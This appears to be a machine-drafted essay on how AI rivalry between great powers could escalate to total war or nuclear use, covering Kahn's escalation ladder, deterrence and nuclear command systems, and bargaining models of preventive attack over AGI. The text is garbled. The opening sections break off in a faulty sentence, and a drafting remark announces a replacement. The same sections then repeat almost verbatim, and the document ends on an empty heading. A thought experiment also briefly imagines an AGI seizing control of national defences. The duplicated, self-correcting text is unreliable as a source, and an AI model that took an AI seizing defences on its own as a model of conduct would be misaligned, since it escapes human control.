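# How AI-driven conflict between great powers could escalate to total war and nuclear use

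## What total war and nuclear escalation mean, and where AI enters

A conflict escalates when it becomes more violent, when its scope widens or when the two sides want more from it. Between great powers, escalation could begin with hacking and spying, proceed to an armed attack on a ship or a data centre, and end in an exchange of nuclear weapons. Great powers compete to have the best artificial intelligence (AI), and their armed forces use it. This has not yet led to a war between them. People disagree about whether it could, and whether such a war would turn nuclear. Most of the terms used in this debate date from the two world wars and the Cold War.

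### Total war

A total war is one in which a state mobilises its whole society, seeks the enemy's complete defeat or destruction, and treats the enemy's economy and population as targets. Historians have never agreed on a single definition. In *Controversy*, a survey of the debate for an encyclopedia of the First World War, Segesser (2014) finds the German historian Stig Förster's scheme the most useful. It has four components: total aims, total methods, total mobilisation, and total control by the state. Förster treats total war as an ideal type, a pure case against which one can measure real wars, and holds that no real war has ever reached it.

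Total war has a forerunner in the "absolute war" of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* is still the standard theoretical work on war. He reasoned, roughly, that each side must expect the other to use all the force it has, and that holding back invites defeat, so in theory violence climbs without pause. In practice it does not, because governments fight for particular aims, and delay and friction give statesmen time to step in. Honig, in *The Idea of Total War*, warns against treating absolute war as an early version of total war, because Clausewitz saw the enemy as a government with an army and thought that destroying the army in battle would make the government give way.

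Right-wing French writers coined the term "total war" in 1915 and 1916. One of them, Léon Daudet, wanted to extend the struggle to politics, trade, industry and banking. Erich Ludendorff, the general who had effectively run Germany's war effort in the last years of the First World War, argued in *Der totale Krieg* (1935) that the target was the enemy people as well as the enemy's armed forces. Honig considers this the element that the earlier idea lacked.

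The Second World War came closest to this type of war, but differed from it in some ways. In February 1943 the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels asked a Berlin audience whether it wanted total war, and the audience roared yes. The wider public was less enthusiastic, and the leadership, according to Honig, again postponed full mobilisation. The war's end did not follow Ludendorff's idea of total war either. Germany surrendered after its regular army lost Berlin, even though millions of men and women could still fight, and there was no popular uprising.

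What makes a war total matters for any forecast about AI. Gas, heavy artillery and bombers played a part in the First World War, but the Western Front Association's *From limited war to total war* puts political and ideological aims first. Honig likewise holds that total war came about because people willed it, not because the modern state had the means. If they are right, better weapons alone do not produce total war, because a government also has to believe that it cannot live with the other side's victory.

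Total war and nuclear use can each occur without the other. The war between Germany and the Soviet Union was about as total as any war has been, and neither side had a nuclear weapon. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan at the end of a long total war, but nuclear weapons could also be used before a war becomes total. Kevin Tebbit, a former head of Britain's defence ministry, told the magazine Prospect that British planners in the Cold War meant to use a single "theatre" nuclear weapon if NATO territory was about to fall, to show readiness to go further and so stop the war before it grew. A state could carry out such a strike while most of its citizens went to work as usual. Even an all-out nuclear exchange, which might destroy whole populations, could happen with little mobilisation because it might be over before anybody had time to mobilise.

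### Five steps

The path from rivalry to nuclear war divides into five steps. Militaries call an action kinetic if it destroys by physical force, and non-kinetic if it works through cyber operations, jamming, deception, influence or economic pressure.

| Step | The decision | Who normally takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-kinetic competition | How deep to go into a rival's networks, laboratories or supply chains; whether to answer an intrusion | Intelligence agencies and cyber commands, within limits that political leaders set |
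| Limited armed attack | Whether a strike on a few targets is worth the likely reply; for the victim, whether to treat it as an isolated act | Heads of government, with ministers and senior commanders |
| General conventional war | Whether to mobilise, what to demand, which targets to leave alone | Governments, in some states with their legislatures; commanders choose many of the targets |
| First nuclear use | Whether to use one or a few weapons, where, and with what message attached | The very few people with authority to order a launch |
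| All-out nuclear exchange | Whether to fire before or after the enemy's warheads land, and at forces or at cities | The same few people on each side, with minutes to do it |

The escalation steps concern weapons and scale, whereas total war concerns aims, effort and targets. A war can therefore become total during the conventional fighting, only after the first nuclear weapon is used, or never. States can also skip steps. Fewer people make the decisions as the stakes rise, which is one reason so much of the literature is about the state of mind of a few leaders.

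Thresholds separate the steps of escalation. A threshold is a line that both sides recognise, or ought to recognise, as dividing one kind of conflict from another. Daniel Post, who trained for nuclear operations at US Strategic Command, gave *Prospect* an example from the war in Ukraine: a Russian strike on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would begin a different war, whereas more Russian air sorties would not. The two sides may draw the line in different places. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state does something that it did not expect the other side to see as crossing a threshold. The historian Beatrice Heuser told the magazine that Cold War experience makes it very questionable whether an adversary reads a state's signals as intended.

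### Kahn's ladder

The best-known account of these thresholds comes from Herman Kahn, an American physicist who became a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to the US Air Force. His book *On Escalation* (1965) arranges the ways a crisis might worsen as a ladder of 44 rungs. *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a page on the fan site Baloogan Campaign Wiki, lists the seven groups into which the rungs fall, from "subcrisis maneuvering" to "civilian central wars". Seven groups have six boundaries, which matches the six thresholds counted in The Harvard Crimson's review of the book (1965), though *Prospect* counts seven.

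The lowest rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder are diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations. Large conventional war is rung 12. Nuclear weapons first go off at rung 15, "barely nuclear war", which Kahn imagined the other side accepting as an accident or a limited episode. The ladder then lists almost thirty further ways of using them. By rung 38, the two sides have fired at each other's nuclear forces in several ways but, Kahn hoped, have still spared the cities. Only the last six rungs lie beyond the city-targeting threshold. The top rung is "spasm or insensate war", in which a state fires everything it has.

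Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) explains Kahn's logic of escalation as a contest in taking risks, like the game of chicken. A state goes up a rung because it believes its opponent will find the new level of risk unbearable and give in. A state is most tempted to do this when it is losing at the present level or fears for its existence, because standing still then looks more dangerous. Kahn used the term "escalation dominance" for the position of a side with a marked advantage in some region of the ladder. Its opponent must either accept the situation or move the fight to a level where it might do better.

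The same article compares the ladder with the first eight months of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine and judges that it holds up well. Russian troops massed on the border (rungs 5 and 6) and crossed it (rung 12), and by October 2022 Moscow was making threats that belong around rungs 15 and 16. This match supports the ladder less than it appears to, because a list of 44 rungs that states may skip or reorder will fit many wars after the fact. All the matched events also fall short of nuclear use. The article itself notes that Russia had a near monopoly on escalation because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. A war between two great powers would not have that imbalance.

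Critics of the ladder mostly accept its lower rungs but doubt the upper ones. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, finds it "too neat", and dangerously misleading without Kahn's own cautions that it was a metaphor and a way to generate scenarios. Arms Control Wonk (2009) objects that the Cold War literature relied heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once someone had used a nuclear weapon. Nobody has experience of managing a war after that point.

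Kahn and his RAND colleague Thomas Schelling disagreed about how catastrophe would arrive. Kahn thought annihilation was unlikely to come by accident, but that nations might choose to escalate to it one rung at a time. Schelling instead pictured two adversaries roped together on a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm. Neither knows exactly where the footing gives way, and each can frighten the other by stepping further down. In this picture, a leader can bring on a war that no one chose, and threats work because of that risk.

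### Deterrence, second strike and NC3

Deterring an attack means convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it would gain. Deterrence is mutual when two states can each do this to the other. Between nuclear powers, those losses could be enormous. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet and Chinese blocs alone.

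The threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attacker only if enough of the forces behind it can survive a first strike. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A counterforce strike tries to remove that ability by targeting the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. It would have to be nearly perfect to have much chance of destroying a large arsenal completely. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has 100 nuclear missiles and its rival can destroy each with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. On average ten survive, and the chance that none does is 0.9^100, or less than one in 30,000. If the probability of destroying each missile rises to 0.99, one survives on average, and the chance that none does is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The attacker would still face a 63 per cent risk that at least one missile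 survives for retaliation.

The independence assumption may not hold for real forces, because an attacker that finds a way to track one submarine can perhaps track them all. A government's beliefs about its forces also matter. If it suspects its missiles would not survive an attack, it has a reason to fire them early, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier.

Weapons are also useless without orders. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the whole apparatus of sensors, links, procedures and people by which a state detects an attack and orders nuclear use, and by which it prevents anyone from doing so without authority. In outline, satellites and radars pick up what may be a launch. Analysts judge whether the signal is real. The warning goes up to whoever holds the authority to respond, that person decides, and communication links carry the order to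 the crews of the missiles, submarines or aircraft. Arrangements differ by country. Maas and her co-authors would be the wrong phrase for a British example, so

That draft broke off in a faulty sentence. The complete section follows and replaces it.

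## What total war and nuclear escalation mean, and where AI enters

A conflict escalates when its violence, its scope or the aims of the two sides grow. Between great powers, escalation could begin with hacking and spying, lead to an armed attack on a ship or a data centre, and end in an exchange of nuclear weapons. Great powers compete to have the best artificial intelligence (AI), and their armed forces use it. This has not yet led to a war between great powers. People disagree about whether it could and whether such a war would turn nuclear, and most of the terms they use date from the two world wars and the Cold War.

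### Total war

In a total war, a state mobilises its whole society, seeks the enemy's complete defeat or destruction, and treats the enemy's economy and population as targets. Historians have never agreed on a single definition. In *Controversy*, a survey of the debate for an encyclopedia of the First World War, Segesser (2014) finds the German historian Stig Förster's scheme the most useful. It has four components: total aims, total methods, total mobilisation, and total control by the state. Förster treats total war as an ideal type, a pure case against which real wars can be measured, and argues that no real war has ever reached it.

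The idea has a forerunner in the "absolute war" of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War*. He reasoned roughly that each side must expect the other to use all the force it has, and that holding back invites defeat, so in theory violence climbs without pause. In practice it does not, because governments fight for particular aims and delay gives statesmen time to step in. Honig, in *The Idea of Total War*, warns against treating absolute war as an early version of total war, because Clausewitz's enemy was a government with an army, and he thought the government would give way once its army was destroyed in battle.

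Right-wing French writers coined "total war" in 1915 and 1916. One of them, Léon Daudet, wanted to extend the struggle to politics, trade, industry and banking. Honig considers the idea incomplete until 1935, when Erich Ludendorff, the general who had effectively run Germany's war effort in the First World War, published *Der totale Krieg* and named the enemy people as a target alongside the enemy's armed forces.

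The Second World War came closest to total war, but it fits the concept poorly in places. In February 1943 the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels asked a Berlin audience whether it wanted total war, and it roared that it did. The wider public was less enthusiastic, and Honig recounts that the leadership again put off full mobilisation. The war's end did not match Ludendorff's idea of total war either. Germany surrendered without a popular uprising once the regular army had lost Berlin, although millions of men and women could still fight.

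Any forecast of whether AI could lead to total war depends on what makes a war total. Gas, heavy artillery and bombers played a part in the First World War, but the Western Front Association's *From limited war to total war* gives more weight to political and ideological aims. Honig likewise argues that total war came about because people willed it, not because the modern state had the means. If they are right, better weapons do not produce total war unless a government also believes that it cannot live with the other side's victory.

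Nuclear use is distinct from total war. The war between Germany and the Soviet Union was about as total as any war has been, and neither side had a nuclear weapon. Against Japan, the United States dropped two atomic bombs at the very end of a long total war. Nuclear use could also come first. Kevin Tebbit, a former head of Britain's defence ministry, told the magazine Prospect that British planners in the Cold War meant to use a "theatre" nuclear weapon if NATO territory was about to fall, to show readiness to go further and so stop the war before it grew. A state could carry out such a strike while most of its citizens went to work as usual. An all-out nuclear exchange might target whole populations and destroy them before either side had done much to mobilise its society for war.

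### Five steps

The path from rivalry to nuclear war divides into five steps. In military usage, kinetic action destroys by physical force, while non-kinetic action works through cyber operations, jamming, deception, influence or economic pressure.

| Step | The decision | Who normally takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-kinetic competition | How deep to go into a rival's networks, laboratories or supply chains; whether to answer an intrusion | Intelligence agencies and cyber commands, within limits that political leaders set |
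| Limited armed attack | Whether a strike on a few targets is worth the likely reply; for the victim, whether to treat it as an isolated act | Heads of government, with ministers and senior commanders |
| General conventional war | Whether to mobilise, what to demand, which targets to leave alone | Governments, in some states with their legislatures; commanders choose many of the targets |
| First nuclear use | Whether to use one or a few weapons, where, and with what message attached | The very few people with authority to order a launch |
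| All-out nuclear exchange | Whether to fire before or after the enemy's warheads land, and at forces or at cities | The same few people on each side, perhaps with minutes to do it |

The escalation steps are defined by weapons and scale, but total war is defined by aims, effort and targets, so a war can become total during the conventional fighting, only after the first nuclear weapon is used, or never. States can also skip steps. As the stakes rise, fewer people make the decisions.

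A threshold is a line between one step and the next that the two sides recognise, or ought to recognise, as separating one kind of conflict from another. Daniel Post, a veteran of US Strategic Command, told Prospect that a Russian strike on NATO supply dumps outside the country would raise the war in Ukraine to a new level, whereas more Russian air sorties would not. But the two sides may draw the line in different places. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state does something that it did not expect the other side to see as crossing a threshold. The historian Beatrice Heuser told the magazine that Cold War experience makes it very questionable whether an adversary reads a state's signals as they were meant.

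### Kahn's ladder

The best-known map of these thresholds comes from Herman Kahn, an American physicist who became a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to the US Air Force. His book *On Escalation* (1965) arranged the ways a crisis might worsen as a ladder of 44 rungs. *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a page on the fan site Baloogan Campaign Wiki, lists the seven groups into which the rungs fall, from "subcrisis maneuvering" to "civilian central wars". The Harvard Crimson (1965) counted six thresholds in its review of the book, which matches the six boundaries between the groups.

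The lowest rungs of Kahn's ladder are diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations. Large conventional war is rung 12. Nuclear weapons are first used at rung 15, "barely nuclear war", which Kahn thought the other side might accept as an accident or a limited episode. Almost thirty further ways of using them follow. By rung 38, the two sides have fired at each other's nuclear forces in several ways but, if the war goes as Kahn hoped, have still spared the cities. Only the last six rungs lie beyond the city-targeting threshold. The top rung is "spasm or insensate war", in which a state fires everything it has.

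Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) explains Kahn's logic as a contest in taking risks, like the game of chicken. A state moves up a rung on the escalation ladder because it believes its opponent will find the new level of risk unbearable and give in. A state is most tempted to climb when it is losing at the present level or fears for its existence, because standing still then looks more dangerous. Kahn used the term "escalation dominance" for the position of a side with a marked advantage in some region of the ladder. Its opponent must either accept the situation or move the fight to a level where it might do better.

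The same article applies the ladder to the first eight months of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine and concludes that it fits well. Russian troops massed on the border (rungs 5 and 6) and crossed it (rung 12), and by October 2022 Moscow was making threats that belong around rungs 15 and 16. This is weaker support than it looks, because a list of 44 items that states may skip or take out of order will fit many wars after the fact. All the matched events also fall below nuclear use. And Russia had, as the article notes, a near monopoly on escalation, unlike either side in a war between two great powers.

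Critics of Kahn's escalation ladder mostly accept its lower rungs and doubt the upper ones. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, told Prospect that the ladder is "too neat" and can mislead dangerously without Kahn's own explanations. Kahn called it a metaphor and a generator of scenarios. Arms Control Wonk (2009) objects that the Cold War literature relied heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once someone had crossed the nuclear threshold. Nobody has experience managing a war between nuclear powers past that point.

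Kahn and his RAND colleague Thomas Schelling disagreed about how catastrophe would arrive. Kahn thought annihilation was unlikely to come by accident, but that nations might choose to climb to it rung by rung. Schelling instead pictured two adversaries roped together on a curved slope that grows steeper towards a chasm. Neither knows exactly where the footing gives way, and each can frighten the other by stepping further down. In this picture, a leader can bring on a war that no one chose, and that risk is what makes the threat effective.

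### Deterrence, second strike and NC3

Deterring an attack means convincing the potential attacker that it would lose more than it would gain. Deterrence is mutual when each of two states can do this to the other. Between nuclear powers, the potential losses are clear. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet and Chinese blocs alone.

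The threat of nuclear retaliation works only if a state has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A sufficiently effective counterforce strike, which targets the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities, can take that ability away. Suppose a state has 100 nuclear missiles, and its rival can destroy each of them with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. Ten survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.9^100, or less than one in 30,000. If the probability of destroying each missile rises to 0.99, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. In this example, an attacker must be nearly perfect to have a substantial chance of eliminating second-strike capability, and would still run a 63 per cent risk of retaliation.

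The independence assumption can fail for real forces, because an attacker who finds a way to track one submarine can perhaps track them all. Governments' beliefs also matter. A government that suspects its missiles would not survive an attack has a reason to fire them early, and a rival that knows this has a reason to fire even earlier.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, communication links, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack, order nuclear use and prevent anyone from launching without authority. In outline, satellites and radars detect a possible launch, and analysts judge whether the signal is real. The warning then goes to whoever holds the authority to respond. If that person orders a nuclear strike, communication links carry the order to the crews of the missiles, submarines or aircraft. Arrangements differ by country.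 Britain's nuclear weapons are all at sea, and Maas and colleagues note that its NC3 supports no conventional operations, while China has land- and sea-based weapons that serve both nuclear and conventional purposes.

Under a policy called launch on warning, a leader fires before the enemy's warheads land, so detecting the attack, checking the warning, making the decision and sending the order must all happen within the flight time of a missile. This leaves little time for the decision itself. Prospect envisages a handful of leaders deciding "within a few minutes", under intolerable pressure. A state confident that its submarines would survive can wait to see whether the warning was real, but one that expects to lose its missiles on the ground has to rely on its sensors.

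### Four roles for AI

AI can be the prize that states compete for. The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University's press, calls the competition an existential contest for the future of civilisation. He opens with a thought experiment set in 2030, in which an American AGI takes control of the country's defences, a Chinese one interprets this as a near-certain attack, and within hours the two have wrecked the technology both societies depend on. He uses AGI and superintelligence interchangeably, but a machine that only matches people would not obviously put its owner beyond challenge. Still, a government that believes, even wrongly, that coming second means ruin has the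 kind of war aim that made earlier wars total.

AI can also be a weapon or a tool for finding targets. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed weapon systems able to select and engage targets without a human operator. Writing after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they doubted that swarms of such weapons would soon kill on the scale of nuclear arms, given the costs and production limits of the time. They worried more about how AI might affect nuclear forces, for instance by guiding cheap naval drones that follow missile submarines. Tracking submarines this way would directly affect the survival probabilities in the example above, and so would a mistaken belief that a rival could do it.

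As an adviser, AI gives assessments or options to the people who make the decisions, which the military calls decision support. The US military used a program called DART to plan logistics as early as the 1991 Gulf War. Such advice can save a commander time, but it can also speed up the fighting until everyone has less time. A person who sees the battlefield solely through a machine's summary makes the decisions only in a limited sense.

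The last role is as an automated part of the nuclear system itself. The Soviet Union built something close to this, without modern AI, in its Perimeter system late in the Cold War. Once switched on in a crisis, Perimeter would launch the arsenal more or less automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, though a small number of human operators remained. Leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths need not fire on a doubtful warning, but a faulty sensor might then start the war. Maas and colleagues found that few states were interested in automating launch decisions and that senior American defence officials insisted on keeping a human in the loop. Software that only advises leaders on how likely a warning is to be genuine can come close to this automated role, because a leader with a few minutes to decide may have little else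 to go on.

There are four competing views of where AI rivalry between great powers could lead. The first is that a state that sees a rival approaching a decisive lead in AI has reason to attack before the rival gets it. The second is that states can keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The third is that the danger lies in AI-assisted fighting turning nuclear by mistake, especially because nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, radars and networks, which strategists call entanglement. The fourth is that nuclear deterrence survives AI, because an attacker still could not count on destroying every weapon that might be used to strike back.

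## The view that a coming AI lead gives rivals reason to attack first

A government that sees a rival about to gain a decisive lead in AI may conclude that its own position will never again be as good, and attack while it still can to stop the rival from becoming stronger. Strategists call this a preventive attack, as distinct from a pre-emptive attack, which a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to strike. Some writers on AI say "pre-emptive" when they mean "preventive".

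In the strongest version of this argument, two governments can end up at war even though both are rational, each knows how strong the other is and will become, and both would prefer a deal.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should nearly always be some deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. They bluff about their strength and their will to fight, or they cannot trust each other to keep the deal, which political scientists call a commitment problem. He traces preventive war to the second reason.

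Suppose the United States is about to build AGI and China is not. Washington could promise not to use its new strength to push China out of disputed waters or dictate terms of trade, and both governments might prefer that promise, if kept, to a war. But once the United States is stronger, it will have good reason to demand more, and no court can hold it to its word. China can foresee this while it could still fight on better terms. The same reasoning applies if China is the one about to build AGI.

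On Fearon's account, the declining state fears the worse peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. He gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over the supply of oil. Hotlines and better intelligence would not remove the problem, because it arises even when both sides understand each other perfectly.

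Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining breaks down when a shift in power is both large and fast. The rising state can buy off its rival with yearly concessions if the shift is slow. If it is fast, the most the rising state can offer before the shift is everything there is to divide at that moment, which may be less than the rival stands to lose.

In a simple model, two states dispute a prize worth one unit a year to whoever holds it. The discount factor d is the weight a state gives next year relative to this year. At d = 0.9, holding the prize forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten years of it. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 this year and p2 from next year on, and the winner keeps the prize forever. War does damage worth cD to the declining state and cR to the rising state, both measured in years of the prize.

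If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p1)/(1 − d) − cD. If it waits, the best it can hope for is the whole prize this year. From next year it must leave the rising state at least what that state could get by fighting, which is p2/(1 − d) − cR, and it keeps the remainder. Powell's general condition for war, applied to this case, says that the declining state attacks when

d·p2 − p1 > (1 − d)(cD + d·cR).

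The left side grows with the coming shift in power, and the right side grows with the cost of war.

The values d = 0.9, p1 = 0.4, p2 = 0.9 and cR = 1 are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI. With these values, fighting now gives the declining state the equivalent of six years of the prize, minus its losses from the war. Waiting gives it one year of the prize now and a share from next year worth two years, which discounting reduces to 1.8, for a total of 2.8. So it attacks if its losses from war would be worth less than 3.2 years of the prize.

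To add nuclear weapons to the model, we can assume that the declining state loses 1 from a conventional war and another 20, twice the value of holding the prize for ever, if its rival retaliates with nuclear weapons. Its expected loss from war is then 1 plus 20 times the chance of retaliation, which is less than 3.2 if the state puts that chance below about 11 per cent. In the model, a government could therefore rationally accept a one-in-ten risk of nuclear attack.

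The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Attacks if war costs it less than | Attacks if it puts the chance of nuclear retaliation below |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.2 | 11% |
| The rising state's later chance of winning is only 0.6 | 0.5 | Does not attack |
| Leaders think it equally likely that the chance will rise to 0.9 or stay at 0.4 | 0.95 | Does not attack |
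| Nuclear retaliation adds 200, not 20 | 3.2 | 1.1% |
| The rising state dictates terms once it is strong | 5 | 20% |

In the two cases without an attack, the loss from even a conventional war, set at 1, outweighs the gain from attacking. The last row follows Fearon's version, in which the rising state makes the demands. With these numbers, the rising state could take the whole prize from the second year on, so the declining state has more reason to fight.

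The model also treats the damage from war as a one-off loss. However large that loss is, a patient enough state will consider it negligible beside a prize that lasts for ever. This seems a poor description of nuclear war. In Powell's own version of preventive war, fighting permanently destroys a fraction of the prize. A very patient state facing the same jump of 0.5 in its rival's chance of winning then attacks only if war would destroy less than a third of the prize. A nuclear exchange between great powers would probably destroy more than that, so the model supports attacking a nuclear power only if the attacker thinks it can probably keep the war from going nuclear.

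### Preventive attack over AGI

The most direct study of whether AGI would create these conditions is by two RAND researchers. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that press a state towards preventive attack and apply them to three scenarios. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 430* (2025), his newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables from a later version of the paper:

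- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how effective the different preventive strategies would be;
- how much those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict in the form of excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The model above includes the shift and the costs directly. The other two variables correspond to the model's assumptions that winning settles the matter for good and that a stronger rival will use its strength. Either assumption could be false. A state that expects a tolerable relationship with a stronger rival has much less reason to fight, and many states have long lived beside stronger neighbours.

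Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. Leaders would also have to believe that force could prevent the shift without setting off a general war that might be just as ruinous. A government seems unlikely to hold all these beliefs at once, and Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war low in absolute terms.

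They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Like a state that is falling behind, a state that already has AGI can be the declining power, because its advantage shrinks when a rival catches up. It would also know from experience what AGI can do, and might have new weapons to attack with. Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war is 0.1 today and will be 0.5 once it has AGI too. With the other numbers unchanged, the monopolist attacks if war would cost it less than 2.6. This is lower than the earlier limit of 3.2, but a state whose AGI could weaken the rival's retaliation might expect a cost well below 2.6.

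Other writers are more worried. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state builds it, mostly because of the commitment problem. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest game, both would do best by cooperating, yet each has reason to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Root also finds that some shared dangers, such as AI that neither player can control, could give them reason to cooperate. The results of such games depend on the assumed payoffs, which are in dispute.

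### Fear for the deterrent

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, describes a more urgent motive in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a state could feel overwhelming pressure to strike first, even with incomplete information, if it believed its rival was close to an unstoppable cyber weapon or to AI that could instantly neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Because the same AI serves civilian and military purposes, the state could easily assume the worst about what its rival was building.

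Losing its nuclear deterrent is worse for a state than falling behind economically or in conventional forces. A state that can destroy its rival's cities can tolerate the rival having a bigger economy and a better army, because the rival still would not dare invade. If AI took that ability away, p2 would jump. Before the jump, the threatened state might hope that its own nuclear weapons would keep the rival from answering a limited attack with nuclear ones, but it could not count on that afterwards.

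Preventive and pre-emptive attacks can result from the same mechanism. Powell points out that if striking first brings a large advantage, a state that holds its fire gives its rival the chance to take that advantage, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often leads to attack by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the benefits of striking first, he does not find them reasoning that one side would always want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more plausible that such an advantage makes other disputes harder to settle, by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

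Brundage gives a further reason for expecting less restraint than in the Cold War. The superpowers reached a fairly stable balance only after a long period of working out ideas such as mutually assured destruction, talking to each other's militaries and agreeing on confidence-building measures, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Fearon, who has a chapter in the same collection, argues that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible. But fear that a rival is about to acquire such a capability could motivate an attack even if the capability is a technical fantasy, a point the editors take from another contributor, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller.

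### Whether leaders would believe it, and in time

Whether a rival attacks depends heavily on what its leaders believe about AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of how states might deter one another from building superintelligence, notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear sceptical that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Leaders who think the American laboratories' approach will fail have no reason to start a war to stop them. In the table above, even leaders who saw a 50% chance of a decisive shift would not attack.

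Rivals may also doubt that coming second is so bad. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race, though not an attack, and gives the country that comes second a positive payoff because it can still adopt the technology once the other has developed it. Burdette and Demelash's framework also supports this doubt. According to Clark, slow spread of AI through the economy and the armed forces lowers the risk, since a state that is behind feels it has time to catch up.

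Clark concludes from this that policymakers ought to know if AI is about to change the world, but that persuading them of it could make them more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would be an odd safety measure, and it may not be possible. IAPS expects China to follow American AI closely and thinks American security is probably too weak to prevent this, so Chinese leaders would have a fair chance of finding out if a decisive lead were coming.

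A government would have to learn of a rival's coming lead at the right moment. Early in the race, the evidence is thin, and a war to prevent something that might never happen is hard to justify. Later, the evidence is better, but the rival may already be too strong. The speed Brundage describes makes a preventive attack more attractive but also harder to carry out, because if the balance can change in weeks, a government has only weeks to notice the change, convince itself and prepare an attack.

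According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and date are unclear. Sarah Kreps, in her own chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous because rivals will misjudge each other. She would prefer a faster and more open race, though Brundage regards the speed itself as a danger. Kreps's remedy would reduce wars that start from a mistake about the rival's progress. It would not address the commitment problem, which arises even when states judge each other correctly, and might worsen it by making power shift faster.

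### Whether an attack would solve the problem

In the model, war settles everything, but a strike on an AI programme would settle much less. An attacker can easily find large data centres, but it may not know which ones matter, where the trained models are stored or how many copies exist. Mueller lists hiding facilities as one way a state could make such an attack look pointless. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres for the same reason.

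*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay posted on an online forum, suggests that physical attacks would delay a rival's advanced AI by perhaps one to five years but not stop it permanently, because the victim could take over the surviving computers and continue. If this rough estimate is about right, the attacker would set its rival back a few years but leave it with a grievance and a strong motive to finish building advanced AI. The attacker could strike again each time the rival recovered, but each strike would risk a larger war. A few years might be enough, however, if the attacker used them to catch up.

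Stealing a rival's AI system is often a better option than bombing it. Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, because the leading AI companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers from stealing their systems. He thinks a shortage of computing power would then be those states' main constraint. This is in tension with his fear of a strike to stop a decisive lead, because a government that can copy its rival's best system has less reason to attack it, at least while it has enough computers to run the copy.

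The model also leaves the declining state only two choices, to fight or to give way. In practice, that state could also build up its own forces or make itself less vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become less vulnerable whatever course AGI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state does not remove the reason for war by limiting its own future strength, since states have set up demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes before. For AI, part of the answer must be that the rival would have to verify the limits, and limits on software are harder to verify than a demilitarised zone.

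### Past decisions on preventive attack

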